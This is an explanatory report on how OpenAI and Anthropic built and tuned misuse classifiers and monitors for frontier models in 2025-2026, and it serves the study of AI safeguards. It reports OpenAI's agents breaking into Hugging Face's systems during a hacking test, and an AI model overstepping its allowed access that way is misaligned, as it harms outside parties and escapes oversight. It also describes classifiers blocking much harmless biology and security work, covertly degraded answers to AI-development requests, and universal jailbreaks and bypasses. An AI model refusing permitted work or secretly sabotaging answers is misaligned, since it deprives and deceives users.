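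Rapid response depends on knowledge that a developer lacks when the hazard is new. In the benchmark, a separate model judged whether each jailbreak had produced a harmful answer, and the researchers had ready-made lists of harmful requests to generate variants from. A developer facing a new hazard has to decide what counts as harmful before it can recognise a successful jailbreak. It also can't work out which other questions to forbid from a single attack, which shows only one way to ask a forbidden question.

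A policy-reading classifier needs the same decision, but it can begin work as soon as the policy exists. It can therefore serve as a stopgap, using a strict policy and a lot of compute, while the developer trains a more accurate classifier that needs less compute. The developer would still have to test the stopgap against human attackers and on real traffic, and might have to accept many wrongful refusals.

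In the nuclear case, Anthropic could in principle have put the government's list of indicators into such a classifier's prompt. That might have saved some of the final four months, but it would not have shortened the government's part of the work.

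## OpenAI's biology monitor and cyber safeguards, 2025 to 2026

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected its coming models to reach "High" capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous abilities. A model at this level could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI has committed not to release one until it is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risk. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as High. The lead time for the safeguards was much longer than the 29 days between the announcement and the release, because early versions were already in use.

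### A trial on weaker models

OpenAI had used these early versions on o3 and many other models still below the High level, according to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). This helped it improve the filters and fix problems in how its staff reviewed flagged conversations. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of o3 to reach the High level.

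ChatGPT agent can browse the web, run code and work with a user's files. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High as a precaution. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 eight weeks earlier. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the release, says the safeguards built on more than a year of work on biological and chemical risks. The UK AI Security Institute began attacking the safeguards in May 2025, at most two and a half months before the release. OpenAI does not say when it started or finished building the monitor, so the lead time could be anywhere from a few months to well over a year.

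Part of the work was defining the hazard. With outside experts, OpenAI mapped how an attacker might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus and listed dozens of techniques for the different phases. It then looked for critical steps, meaning those that an attacker cannot skip, that several kinds of attacker share, and where an AI model would help greatly.

OpenAI used this map to write a taxonomy with three main categories. Weaponisation covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders. High-risk dual-use biology covers help that would let someone design, modify or spread a self-replicating agent, even if the user wants to make a vaccine. Low-risk dual-use biology covers general explanations. OpenAI trained the model to refuse weaponisation requests and to keep its answers on dual-use subjects too general to act on.

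### A topic classifier and a reasoning model

The monitor has two tiers. The first is a fast classifier that detects whether a text relates to biology. If it does, the second tier, a reasoning model, assigns the answer to a category of the taxonomy, which determines whether the user may see it. The system checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

As in Anthropic's cascade, the first tier saves compute, but it only has to recognise a subject, which is easier than recognising an attack. To get past it, an attacker has to hide that the conversation is about biology.

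OpenAI published recall and precision figures for each tier. Recall is the share of relevant texts that the tier flags, and precision is the share of flagged texts that are relevant.

| Tier | Has to find | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Anything related to biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model | Weaponisation or high-risk dual-use content | 83.8% | 64.7% |

If the tiers made their mistakes independently, the monitor would catch 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%, of dangerous texts. That is a poor estimate for real use, because OpenAI tested the first tier on texts resembling ordinary traffic and the second on deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version. The second tier would presumably do better on simple requests, but a determined attacker would not send those.

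Heidecke had told Axios that the company basically needed "near perfection" and that human reviewers had to catch what the automated systems missed (Axios, *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). The monitor falls far short of that standard on hard cases, so OpenAI relies partly on account enforcement and on the model's own training, which by itself produced a safe reply to 87.9% of hard prompts from biologists.

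To enforce its rules on accounts, OpenAI scans conversations automatically for signs of misuse, and staff review suspicious accounts with help from experts on biological threats. They ban offenders, try to stop them from returning under new accounts, and may report extreme cases to the police. OpenAI expects an attacker to need weeks or months of persistent questioning, which gives reviewers time to act. When it sent two days of red teaming traffic through this process, the system queued every active red teamer for review and staff banned them all. The red teamers' job was to request forbidden material, so the result is weaker evidence that the process would catch an attacker who spreads a few careful questions over several months.

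### How many harmless answers the monitor blocks

In the test of the reasoning model, 35.3% of the texts it flagged were permitted. This is not the false-positive rate. With p for precision, s for recall and π for the harmful share of the test set, that rate is:

f = πs(1 − p) / (p(1 − π))

f was about 46% if half the test set was harmful, and about 11% if a fifth was. OpenAI does not give the share, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate even for this test. The rate on live traffic must be far lower, since the test set consisted of hard biology cases and most real conversations never reach the second tier. OpenAI says it favoured recall over precision and that the monitor will sometimes block safe uses, but neither this system card nor the one for GPT-5 reports how often.

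GPT-6 Astra, a later model that OpenAI released in September 2026, provides more evidence. When OpenAI tests how much biology a model knows, it reports one score that counts refusals as wrong and another that counts them as right. The difference is roughly the share of questions the model refused. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores of 48.4% and 63.5% on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures that scientists had used themselves, so Astra refused about 15% of the questions. It refused about 4% on a similar test based on published procedures.

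Many working biologists ask questions like these, but the refusals are partly intentional. OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that it considered detailed help with failed experiments risky and would err on the side of caution with the general public. It also planned to give vetted institutions a less restricted model that would answer dual-use questions in detail but still refuse to help with weaponisation. OpenAI was still building this programme when it released ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, so biologists faced the stricter limits before they could apply for an exemption.

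### What outside testers found in the biology safeguards

OpenAI found that most expert red teamers could not judge whether an answer about biology was dangerous, and that most biologists had little experience with jailbreaking, so it put them together in teams for the most sophisticated tests of its biology safeguards.

The table lists the main outside tests before the releases of ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August. FAR.AI is a research organisation that tests AI systems for safety, and Gray Swan is a company that runs red teaming competitions.

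| Testers | Target | Effort | Findings | State at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 red teamers with relevant PhDs | ChatGPT agent | Not given | 179 submissions, 16 of them above OpenAI's risk thresholds | OpenAI had fixed each of the 16 or judged the content permissible |
| FAR.AI | ChatGPT agent | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial vulnerabilities | No attack beat every layer |
| UK AI Security Institute | o3, then ChatGPT agent | Four rounds | Seven universal attacks | OpenAI had patched all seven |
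| 19 red teamers with biology PhDs | GPT-5 | About 380 hours over ten days | 46 reports, three with practically useful content | The monitor would have blocked those three |
| FAR.AI | GPT-5 | 80 hours over one week | Several partial vulnerabilities, and one possible full attack that badly degraded the answers | OpenAI left some fixes until after release |
| Gray Swan | GPT-5 | 28,367 attempts | 277 reports | In a sample of 60, the monitor would have blocked all 58 that were harmful |
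| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-5 | Ongoing since May | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which beat every layer | OpenAI was still patching the last one |

The institute's seven universal attacks are the most important result for ChatGPT agent. Unlike a real attacker, its testers could read OpenAI's policy and the monitor's reasoning, and OpenAI had switched off account bans for them. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the two teams met about once a week from May until the release of GPT-5, and the institute sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

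OpenAI fixed some of these by retraining its classifiers on the attacks. Others were faults in the product's configuration that let harmful text in or out without the monitor checking it, so retraining would not have fixed them.

*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that once a company has fixed every flaw its testers found, outsiders no longer know how hard it is to find another. The system card for ChatGPT agent supports this objection. When OpenAI published the card, it had patched the seven attacks but had not yet given the institute the updated system to retest. The next month, the institute had a jailbreak that beat every layer of safeguards around GPT-5. OpenAI used the same monitor for both products, so this was a new flaw in a system it had just repaired.

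There is some evidence that vulnerabilities became harder to find. OpenAI reports that the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. By then, finding a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and triggered many alerts, which would probably have got an ordinary user banned. OpenAI also reports more than 5,000 hours of testing across three other campaigns. But it does not report how many hours the institute needed for each universal attack, so there is no biology figure to compare with the 27 to 100 hours that Anthropic's bounty participants reported.

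OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent helps novices. People with scientific training in other fields took hour-long written tests on making abrin, a plant poison, and anthrax, with and without the agent. Their average score on abrin was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On anthrax, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. The results are evidence against a large benefit, but OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large one, and hour-long tests are a poor proxy for the weeks of effort in OpenAI's threat model.

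### What GPT-5 could reuse

GPT-5 required little new work on the biology filter itself. OpenAI used the same two tiers and did not retest their recall and precision. It reprinted the results from ChatGPT agent, which was possible because both tiers assess only text. OpenAI still had outside testers attack the complete system again, since different jailbreaks may work on a new model.

The main addition was for the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. A dangerous request sent through the API may come from the developer or from one of the developer's customers, and OpenAI has to know which before it can ban anyone. It therefore introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each customer's requests, so that OpenAI can block one customer without cutting off the whole product. OpenAI can also withhold an answer until the monitor has finished checking it.

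Safeguarding a second product against the same hazard thus took about a month or less, compared with more than a year of groundwork for the first. This helps predict how long safeguards will take for a new model, but not for a new hazard.

### Cyber safeguards before Astra

OpenAI's cyber safeguards went through a series of releases in 2026.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI treats a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time |
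| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Thinking becomes the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability |
| By early August | GPT-5.6 Sol is in use, with new classifiers that read its activations |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

OpenAI was starting a pilot of trusted access for cyber work on the day of its first High cybersecurity rating, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. In biology, OpenAI had introduced restrictions before vetted access. It introduced both together for cyber, probably because so many legitimate users would otherwise have lost the help they needed.

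A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described cyber safeguards that built on those for GPT-5.3-Codex. As with biology, extending an existing filter to another model was quick. OpenAI does not say how long the first cyber safeguards took to build. If OpenAI started only after its July 2025 tests found ChatGPT agent below High in cybersecurity, it had less than seven months to build them. But it may well have started earlier, as it did in biology.

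The safeguards were not robust at first. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for a later model, GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, even when the model acted as an agent over several turns.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added another layer of classifiers that read the model's activations while it writes, according to the AI security company NeuralTrust. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a second check decides whether to continue. By then the two-tier monitor covered cybersecurity as well as biology. Its second tier was a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, so OpenAI could in principle have added cybersecurity by writing a new policy and training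 a new topic classifier, without changing the rest of the system.

OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. A thousand GPUs could do this in about a month. Automated attackers can make up for some of the shortage of human testers, but they find only the kinds of attack they were designed to look for.

### Twenty-seven days before the release of Astra

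On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

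OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) compares the company's cyber warning with its June 2025 announcement on biology. Release came 29 days after the warning in biology and 27 days after it in cyber. In both cases OpenAI already had safeguards and did not wait for proof before strengthening them. In 2025 it issued the warning before naming any model that had reached the new level, but in 2026 it already had the model and paused some of the work on it.

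OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes three changes to the protections against misuse. New training made the model refuse more jailbreaks. The model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. The monitor also considers more context for high-risk users, so that it can recognise an attack spread over several conversations.

On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison may overstate Astra's advantage because, according to OpenAI's system card, attacker models wrote the fixed set of jailbreaks to get past earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly on it. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that had not supplied any of Astra's training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had learned to recognise them. Astra's 8.5% failure rate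 is also high when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. The attacker would still have to get past the classifiers, which these tests leave out.

The 27 days cannot all be counted as work on misuse filters. That summer, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring, and restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August. It also built a monitor that stops Astra itself from taking unauthorised actions. The same staff may have worked on both misuse by users and unauthorised actions by models, and OpenAI does not say when it began or finished any individual safeguard.

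The last tests ran very close to the release. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it was still running a new wave of red teaming. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that new rounds of automated red teaming had validated the improvements. OpenAI had also checked Astra against the jailbreaks found in earlier test periods, which was quick because testers had collected them over the preceding months.

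### Limiting access to Astra's cyber abilities

OpenAI released Astra widely but kept its most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. It planned to offer them next to members of Daybreak Blue, its access programme for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI says it used this level of access for its published results on Astra's ability to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), so the programme gives members far more than general security advice.

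This arrangement let OpenAI release the model before it had found a boundary that suits most security professionals. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. It also warned that they might flag legitimate activity by mistake, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). These mistakes could affect long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. If the monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops.

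*Path to Astra* gives no rate for these mistakes. OpenAI says it will calibrate the safeguards further after the release, so it judged them robust enough to release Astra before it had reduced wrongful blocks to the level it wanted.

### Why the cyber boundary is harder to draw

OpenAI reused most of its biology system for cyber, including the two tiers, account enforcement, vetted access and the procedure for fixing jailbreaks. The taxonomy, the examples that biologists had labelled and the map of how an attacker would make a biological weapon did not carry over. OpenAI had to decide from scratch which cyber requests to forbid, and that decision is harder in cyber than in biology.

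In biology, OpenAI can usually give the public a general answer and leave out the practical details. A student who wants to understand how viruses spread loses little from this. In cybersecurity, however, a programmer with a broken login system needs working code, and a general explanation of secure logins may not help.

Defenders also have to do much of what attackers do. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in an operating system and wrote a program that used one to take control. OpenAI then had it write reports and fixes for the system's makers, which is the only step an attacker wouldn't need. A filter that blocked the exploit would also have blocked the proof that the flaw was serious. Since the conversation may not reveal whether the tester has permission, it makes sense for OpenAI to set different limits for different users.

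The topic classifier probably also saves less compute in cyber than in biology, because passwords, permissions and networks come up all the time in a coding product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier uses 0.1 units of compute per conversation and the reasoning model uses 10 units per conversation it checks. If 2% of conversations on a chat service concern biology, the average is 0.1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.3 units per conversation. If 40% of conversations in a coding product touched on security, the average would be 0.1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.1 units, nearly fourteen times as much.

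Speed may be the most serious difference between biology and cyber misuse. OpenAI's biology safeguards assume that an attacker needs weeks or months, during which staff can notice and ban the account. Astra finished its operating system exploit within 12 hours. In another test, it took 29 hours to break out of the protections of a browser version that lacked some of the usual defences, and 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. A two-day human review, which would be quick for biology, would be too late to stop attacks like these. Repairing a jailbreak after someone has used it would also be too late, so a cyber safeguard has to stop more attacks at the first attempt.

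A developer can run an exploit on a test machine to see whether it works, but only an expert can judge whether laboratory instructions are dangerous. Automated red teaming should therefore be more reliable in cyber than in biology, and quicker to repeat after each change. Developers still have to decide which requests the filter should block.

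## Anthropic's cyber safeguards between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, April to June 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public, largely because it was so good at breaking into software. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with classifiers that pass cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. This is the closest public case of a developer finding a dangerous ability first and building the safeguard afterwards. But Anthropic already had detectors for cyber misuse in April, and it released Fable 5 knowing that the classifiers would stop a lot of harmless work.

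| Date (2026) | Step | Weeks before Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 with six detectors for cyber misuse | About 18 |
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version of Mythos Preview | 15 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts it to selected partners | 9 |
| 16 April | Anthropic releases Opus 4.7, which carries the trial cyber safeguards | About 8 |
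| Between about 9 May and the launch | Anthropic doubles the staff working on the problem | 4 or less |
| 28 May | Anthropic says it expects to release a Mythos-class model within weeks | Under 2 |
| 2 June | Anthropic says it has yet to develop the safeguards it needs | 1 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 0 |

### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes results from a test on flaws in the Firefox browser. The previous model, Opus 4.6, turned the flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the test with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181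 working exploits.

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction, according to a footnote in the system card. In 2025, Anthropic had released Opus 4 under a stricter standard from that policy as a precaution. For Mythos Preview, it set a condition outside the policy, so it could also decide when the safeguards were good enough.

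In its April announcement, Anthropic said it planned to develop filters that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It would launch them with an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk, and refine them on that model before releasing one as strong as Mythos Preview to the public.

Meanwhile, linear probes monitored the partners' use of Mythos Preview for three kinds of request. Prohibited uses, such as writing a computer worm, are almost never harmless. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are sometimes harmless but could do great damage. Ordinary dual uses, such as looking for vulnerabilities, are usually harmless. The probes didn't block any requests, because the partners needed to do all of these things except perhaps the prohibited uses.

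This arrangement resembled a shadow deployment, but on unusual traffic. Anthropic could learn from it how often a filter would interrupt professional defenders, but very little about ordinary programmers or attackers.

### Cyber filters before April

Anthropic had begun applying its classifier research to cyber misuse at least two months before it announced Mythos Preview. Cyber Security News reported that Anthropic added six probes for cyber misuse when it released Opus 4.6 in early February. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was also expanding its ability to block malicious traffic and expected this to cause friction for legitimate security researchers. Anthropic later described Opus 4.6 as having no blocking cyber safeguards, so the probes probably served mainly to alert its staff.

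The probes were similar to those in the redesigned constitutional classifiers, which had finished their month of shadow deployment on 1 January. Anthropic therefore had a tested kind of detector that used little compute, and needed examples of cyber misuse to train the new probes.

Anthropic also had a chance to learn what Mythos Preview could do before announcing it, because staff had already been using it for six weeks. The company does not say when in those weeks it recognised how strong the model's cyber abilities were, or when it decided to build a blocking filter.

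Anthropic released the trial safeguards with Claude Opus 4.7, which Tech Jacks Solutions dates to 16 April, nine days after the announcement. They automatically blocked requests that suggested prohibited or high-risk cyber uses. Anthropic almost certainly didn't build them in nine days, since an ordinary repair to an existing classifier takes the company up to ten days. It must have done most of the work on this first blocking version before April.

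Anthropic had also experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training, so mistakes by the filter mattered less. Security professionals whose work the filter blocked could apply to a new Cyber Verification Program. The release gave Anthropic about eight weeks of ordinary customers' requests in which to find false positives. It was probably less informative about attackers, because someone with a good jailbreak has less reason to risk exposing it on a weaker model and may prefer to wait for the stronger one.

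### The last two weeks

On 28 May, when it released Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic wrote that it was making swift progress on the safeguards and expected to bring Mythos-class models to all customers in the coming weeks. Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026) reported this the same day. Five days later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later.

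A breakthrough in the final week is possible but unlikely. Under the June statement, the safeguards had to be both strong and precise. On launch day, Anthropic said that they were robust enough for a general release, but admitted that they were stricter than ideal. It seems to have made them strong enough, by its own judgement, and put off making them precise.

Adding staff also helped. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in the month before the launch, the company moved staff from various teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. It gives no headcount, and the extra staff could not have shortened the trial on live traffic.

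Anthropic may also have faced commercial pressure. The launch came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Nothing shows that the filing changed the decision, but outsiders cannot check because Anthropic was judging its own readiness.

### What the classifiers divert

Fable 5 and a restricted version called Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Project Glasswing's partners got Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards lifted. Everyone else got Fable 5, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. A fourth safeguard, for requests about developing advanced AI, worked differently at first.

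Anthropic designed the cyber classifiers to catch exploit writing and other parts of an attack, such as scouting a target and moving between computers inside a network. The classifiers also cover more than Anthropic planned in April, when it intended to block prohibited uses and most high-risk dual uses. By June it was treating requests to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous and blocking them too, although in April it had put them in the category where harmless use is common.

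When a classifier fires, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, and the user gets a notice. With this fallback, a false positive harms the user much less than a refusal would. Before 9 June, Opus models were the strongest that ordinary customers could use, so a programmer whose request went to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than before that date. A developer that has a capable older model it considers safe can therefore tolerate more false positives.

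The fallback did not work everywhere. Companies using Anthropic's basic programming interface got a refusal by default and had to write their own software to handle the refusal (Digital Applied, 2026).

Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. It wants the records to find attacks spread over many requests and identify false positives.

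### How the safety margin saved time

Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier rates the danger of each request from 0 to 100. It gives a request for an exploit a score of 90, but a jailbreak lowers the score to 45. The disguised request would get through if the classifier blocked everything above 60, but not if it blocked everything above 30. The lower threshold would also block every harmless request that scores between 30 and 60, which might include a programmer's question about why a login page accepts the wrong password.

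Anthropic argues that the margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. A user who slightly fools the classifier may get answers only to requests inside the margin, which were probably harmless anyway. A more serious jailbreak gives access to one dangerous ability, and a universal jailbreak gives access to a whole class of them. The argument is reasonable if the margin surrounds the dangerous requests. But an attacker who finds a disguise that the classifier does not recognise at all may get answers to dangerous requests too.

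The margin saved time because the slowest part of building a cyber filter is telling defenders apart from attackers who make the same requests. That takes examples from real customers, repeated tuning and a new round of attacks after each change. With a large margin, a developer can release the model first and do much of this work afterwards.

Anthropic took the same approach further in biology and chemistry. It kept its earlier classifiers, which blocked a narrow set of questions about weapons, and added a filter for Fable 5 that sends most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking only the narrow set was enough, because it worried about well-resourced attackers and because the models could now do more real scientific work. For example, Mythos-class models had beaten specialised software at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a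 virus used in gene therapy.

Like the first tier of OpenAI's monitor, such a filter mostly has to recognise a subject, which is easier than recognising whether a request is dangerous. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were too broad. It promised that a small number of researchers would get access without the biology and chemistry filters in the following weeks, so most biologists lost Fable 5's help before they could ask for an exemption.

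### The tests before release

With the classifiers set to block, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking. These tests included no attempts to get past the safeguards, so they show only that the classifiers can detect undisguised attacks. An outside partner tried harmful requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of the requests, but each attempt was a single message, whereas real hacking with a model takes many.

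In a longer test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get the model to complete a short hacking task, and could restart or go back whenever a classifier blocked it. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 resisted the attacker better than its earlier public models did. Most of the tasks were simple, and some only involved encrypting files on a remote computer. The company says it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks.

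Human attackers spent more than 1,000 hours on an external bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. That is less than the 1,736 hours that participants spent on Anthropic's redesigned CBRN classifiers, and probably less than a third of the effort in Anthropic's first bounty. If attackers found universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of one per 500 hours, they would still find none in 1,000 hours about one time in seven.

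The most worrying result came from the UK AI Security Institute, which made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. The institute had found seven universal attacks on the safeguards of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent over several rounds, so Anthropic had reason to expect that it would complete the jailbreak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes breaking the cyber safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

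Anthropic wanted jailbreaks to take enough time and resources that it could detect them before anyone used them widely, rather than to make its safeguards perfect. This approach is riskier in cyber than in biology because a cyberattack can be over within hours.

### How much harmless work the filters stopped

Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this covers every fallback, including correct ones, so it is an upper limit on disruption, not a false-positive rate. Because Anthropic published the figure on launch day, it presumably comes from testers and early customers, whose work may differ from the public's.

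The figure also counts sessions, while the company's earlier figures mostly counted requests. If a session had twenty requests, a number chosen only for illustration, and each had the same independent chance of triggering a classifier, a rate of 5% per session would correspond to about 0.26% per request. Anthropic's CBRN filter had flagged 0.05% of requests in December 2025, so Fable 5's filters may have stopped a share several times as large.

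The effect depended heavily on the subject. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small, unreviewed study, tested Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from a public exam set, fifteen from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
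| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The test ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a blocked question returned an error message instead of an answer from Opus 4.8. Such an error can halt a long automated job.

The write-up's 36% false-positive rate depends on the choice of subjects and counts the blocks as errors. But the classifier was probably doing roughly what Anthropic intended. Anthropic had said that it would divert most biology and chemistry requests, and the classifier stopped 43 of the 60 questions (72%) in the four subjects closest to those fields. The rates for individual subjects are imprecise because each had only fifteen questions, and Anthropic could have changed the classifier at any time after the test.

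The zero for computer security doesn't show that security professionals had an easier time, because exam questions cover concepts and the cyber classifiers target practical work. According to Digital Applied, Anthropic left out Fable 5's score on ProgramBench because the task triggers those classifiers. ProgramBench involves reconstructing a program from its compiled form, which is similar to what malware analysts do every day.

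Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", Goldman reports. Dianne Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product, told Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*) that the company was deliberately being more conservative at launch and that some legitimate scientific or security work might go to Opus 4.8. She expected this to happen less often as testing continued.

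### The hidden safeguards

Anthropic did not want Fable 5 to help competitors build advanced AI systems that lack good safeguards, so it added classifiers for requests about developing frontier language models, such as how to build the infrastructure for training them. When a classifier flagged a request, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer less useful and did not tell the user.

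The company disclosed this in the 319-page system card. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the company's estimate that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. AI researchers noticed within hours and were furious. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the secrecy appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to protect their monopolies.

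By 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible by sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as with cyber and biology requests. According to the company's explanation, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, "which takes time to get right". Anthropic said a hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly, so it could ship one quickly with very few false positives.

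The explanation is plausible because an attacker who sees a notice knows the attempt has failed and can keep rewording the request until the notice disappears. The developer then has to widen the filter to cover the rewordings, and the wider filter catches more harmless requests. Without a notice, the attacker has to judge whether an answer is worse than it should be, which is hard for anyone who doesn't already know the correct answer.

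Harmless users face the same difficulty. An engineer flagged by mistake may build on a bad answer and not find out why the project failed. Users can't report errors they don't know about, so the estimate of very few false positives is almost impossible to check. Anthropic also gave up some of the benefit of secrecy when it published the policy, because researchers then knew to be suspicious.

Anthropic then began replacing a hidden safeguard with a visible one within days. The classifiers and the fallback already existed, so the company only had to connect them. It is very unlikely to have completed the slow work on robustness in that time, and probably accepted a weaker or broader filter instead. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might get more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

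### Whether nine weeks is a fair lead time

The nine weeks exclude work that Anthropic had already done. Anthropic had decided to guard against cyber misuse by early February at the latest, when it released Opus 4.6 with detectors for such misuse. Fable 5's filters came at least four months after that decision. Those four months exclude the time spent building the Opus 4.6 detectors and the much longer research on constitutional classifiers, which outsiders first attacked in 2024. Anthropic describes Fable 5's classifiers as an extension of that research with extra coverage.

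The cyber filter was still imprecise on 9 June. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch but was still using a wide safety margin. Anthropic therefore needed more than seven months from the first detectors to build a cyber filter that caused security professionals little trouble, and may not have had one even then. The filter's robustness was also uncertain, because on 12 June a reported bypass led to a US government order that made Anthropic suspend Fable 5.

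Nine weeks is a fair estimate for the narrower task of making filters much stricter when the developer already has a working classifier method, a first blocking version close to release, staff it can move from other teams and a good model to fall back on. A developer that lacked any of these would probably need longer. Anthropic could also choose when to stop improving the filters. If it had required them to be as precise as its earlier CBRN classifiers, the public would have waited well past June for Fable 5.

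## Repairing and tuning Fable 5's safeguards after release, June to December 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that it knew were too strict. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company promised to reduce false positives as quickly as it could. Three days after the release, the US government restricted the model because of a reported bypass. Anthropic trained a classifier in response, but this first change increased false positives. The company began loosening the filters in August.

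| Date (2026) | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 3 |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | 17 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | 21 |
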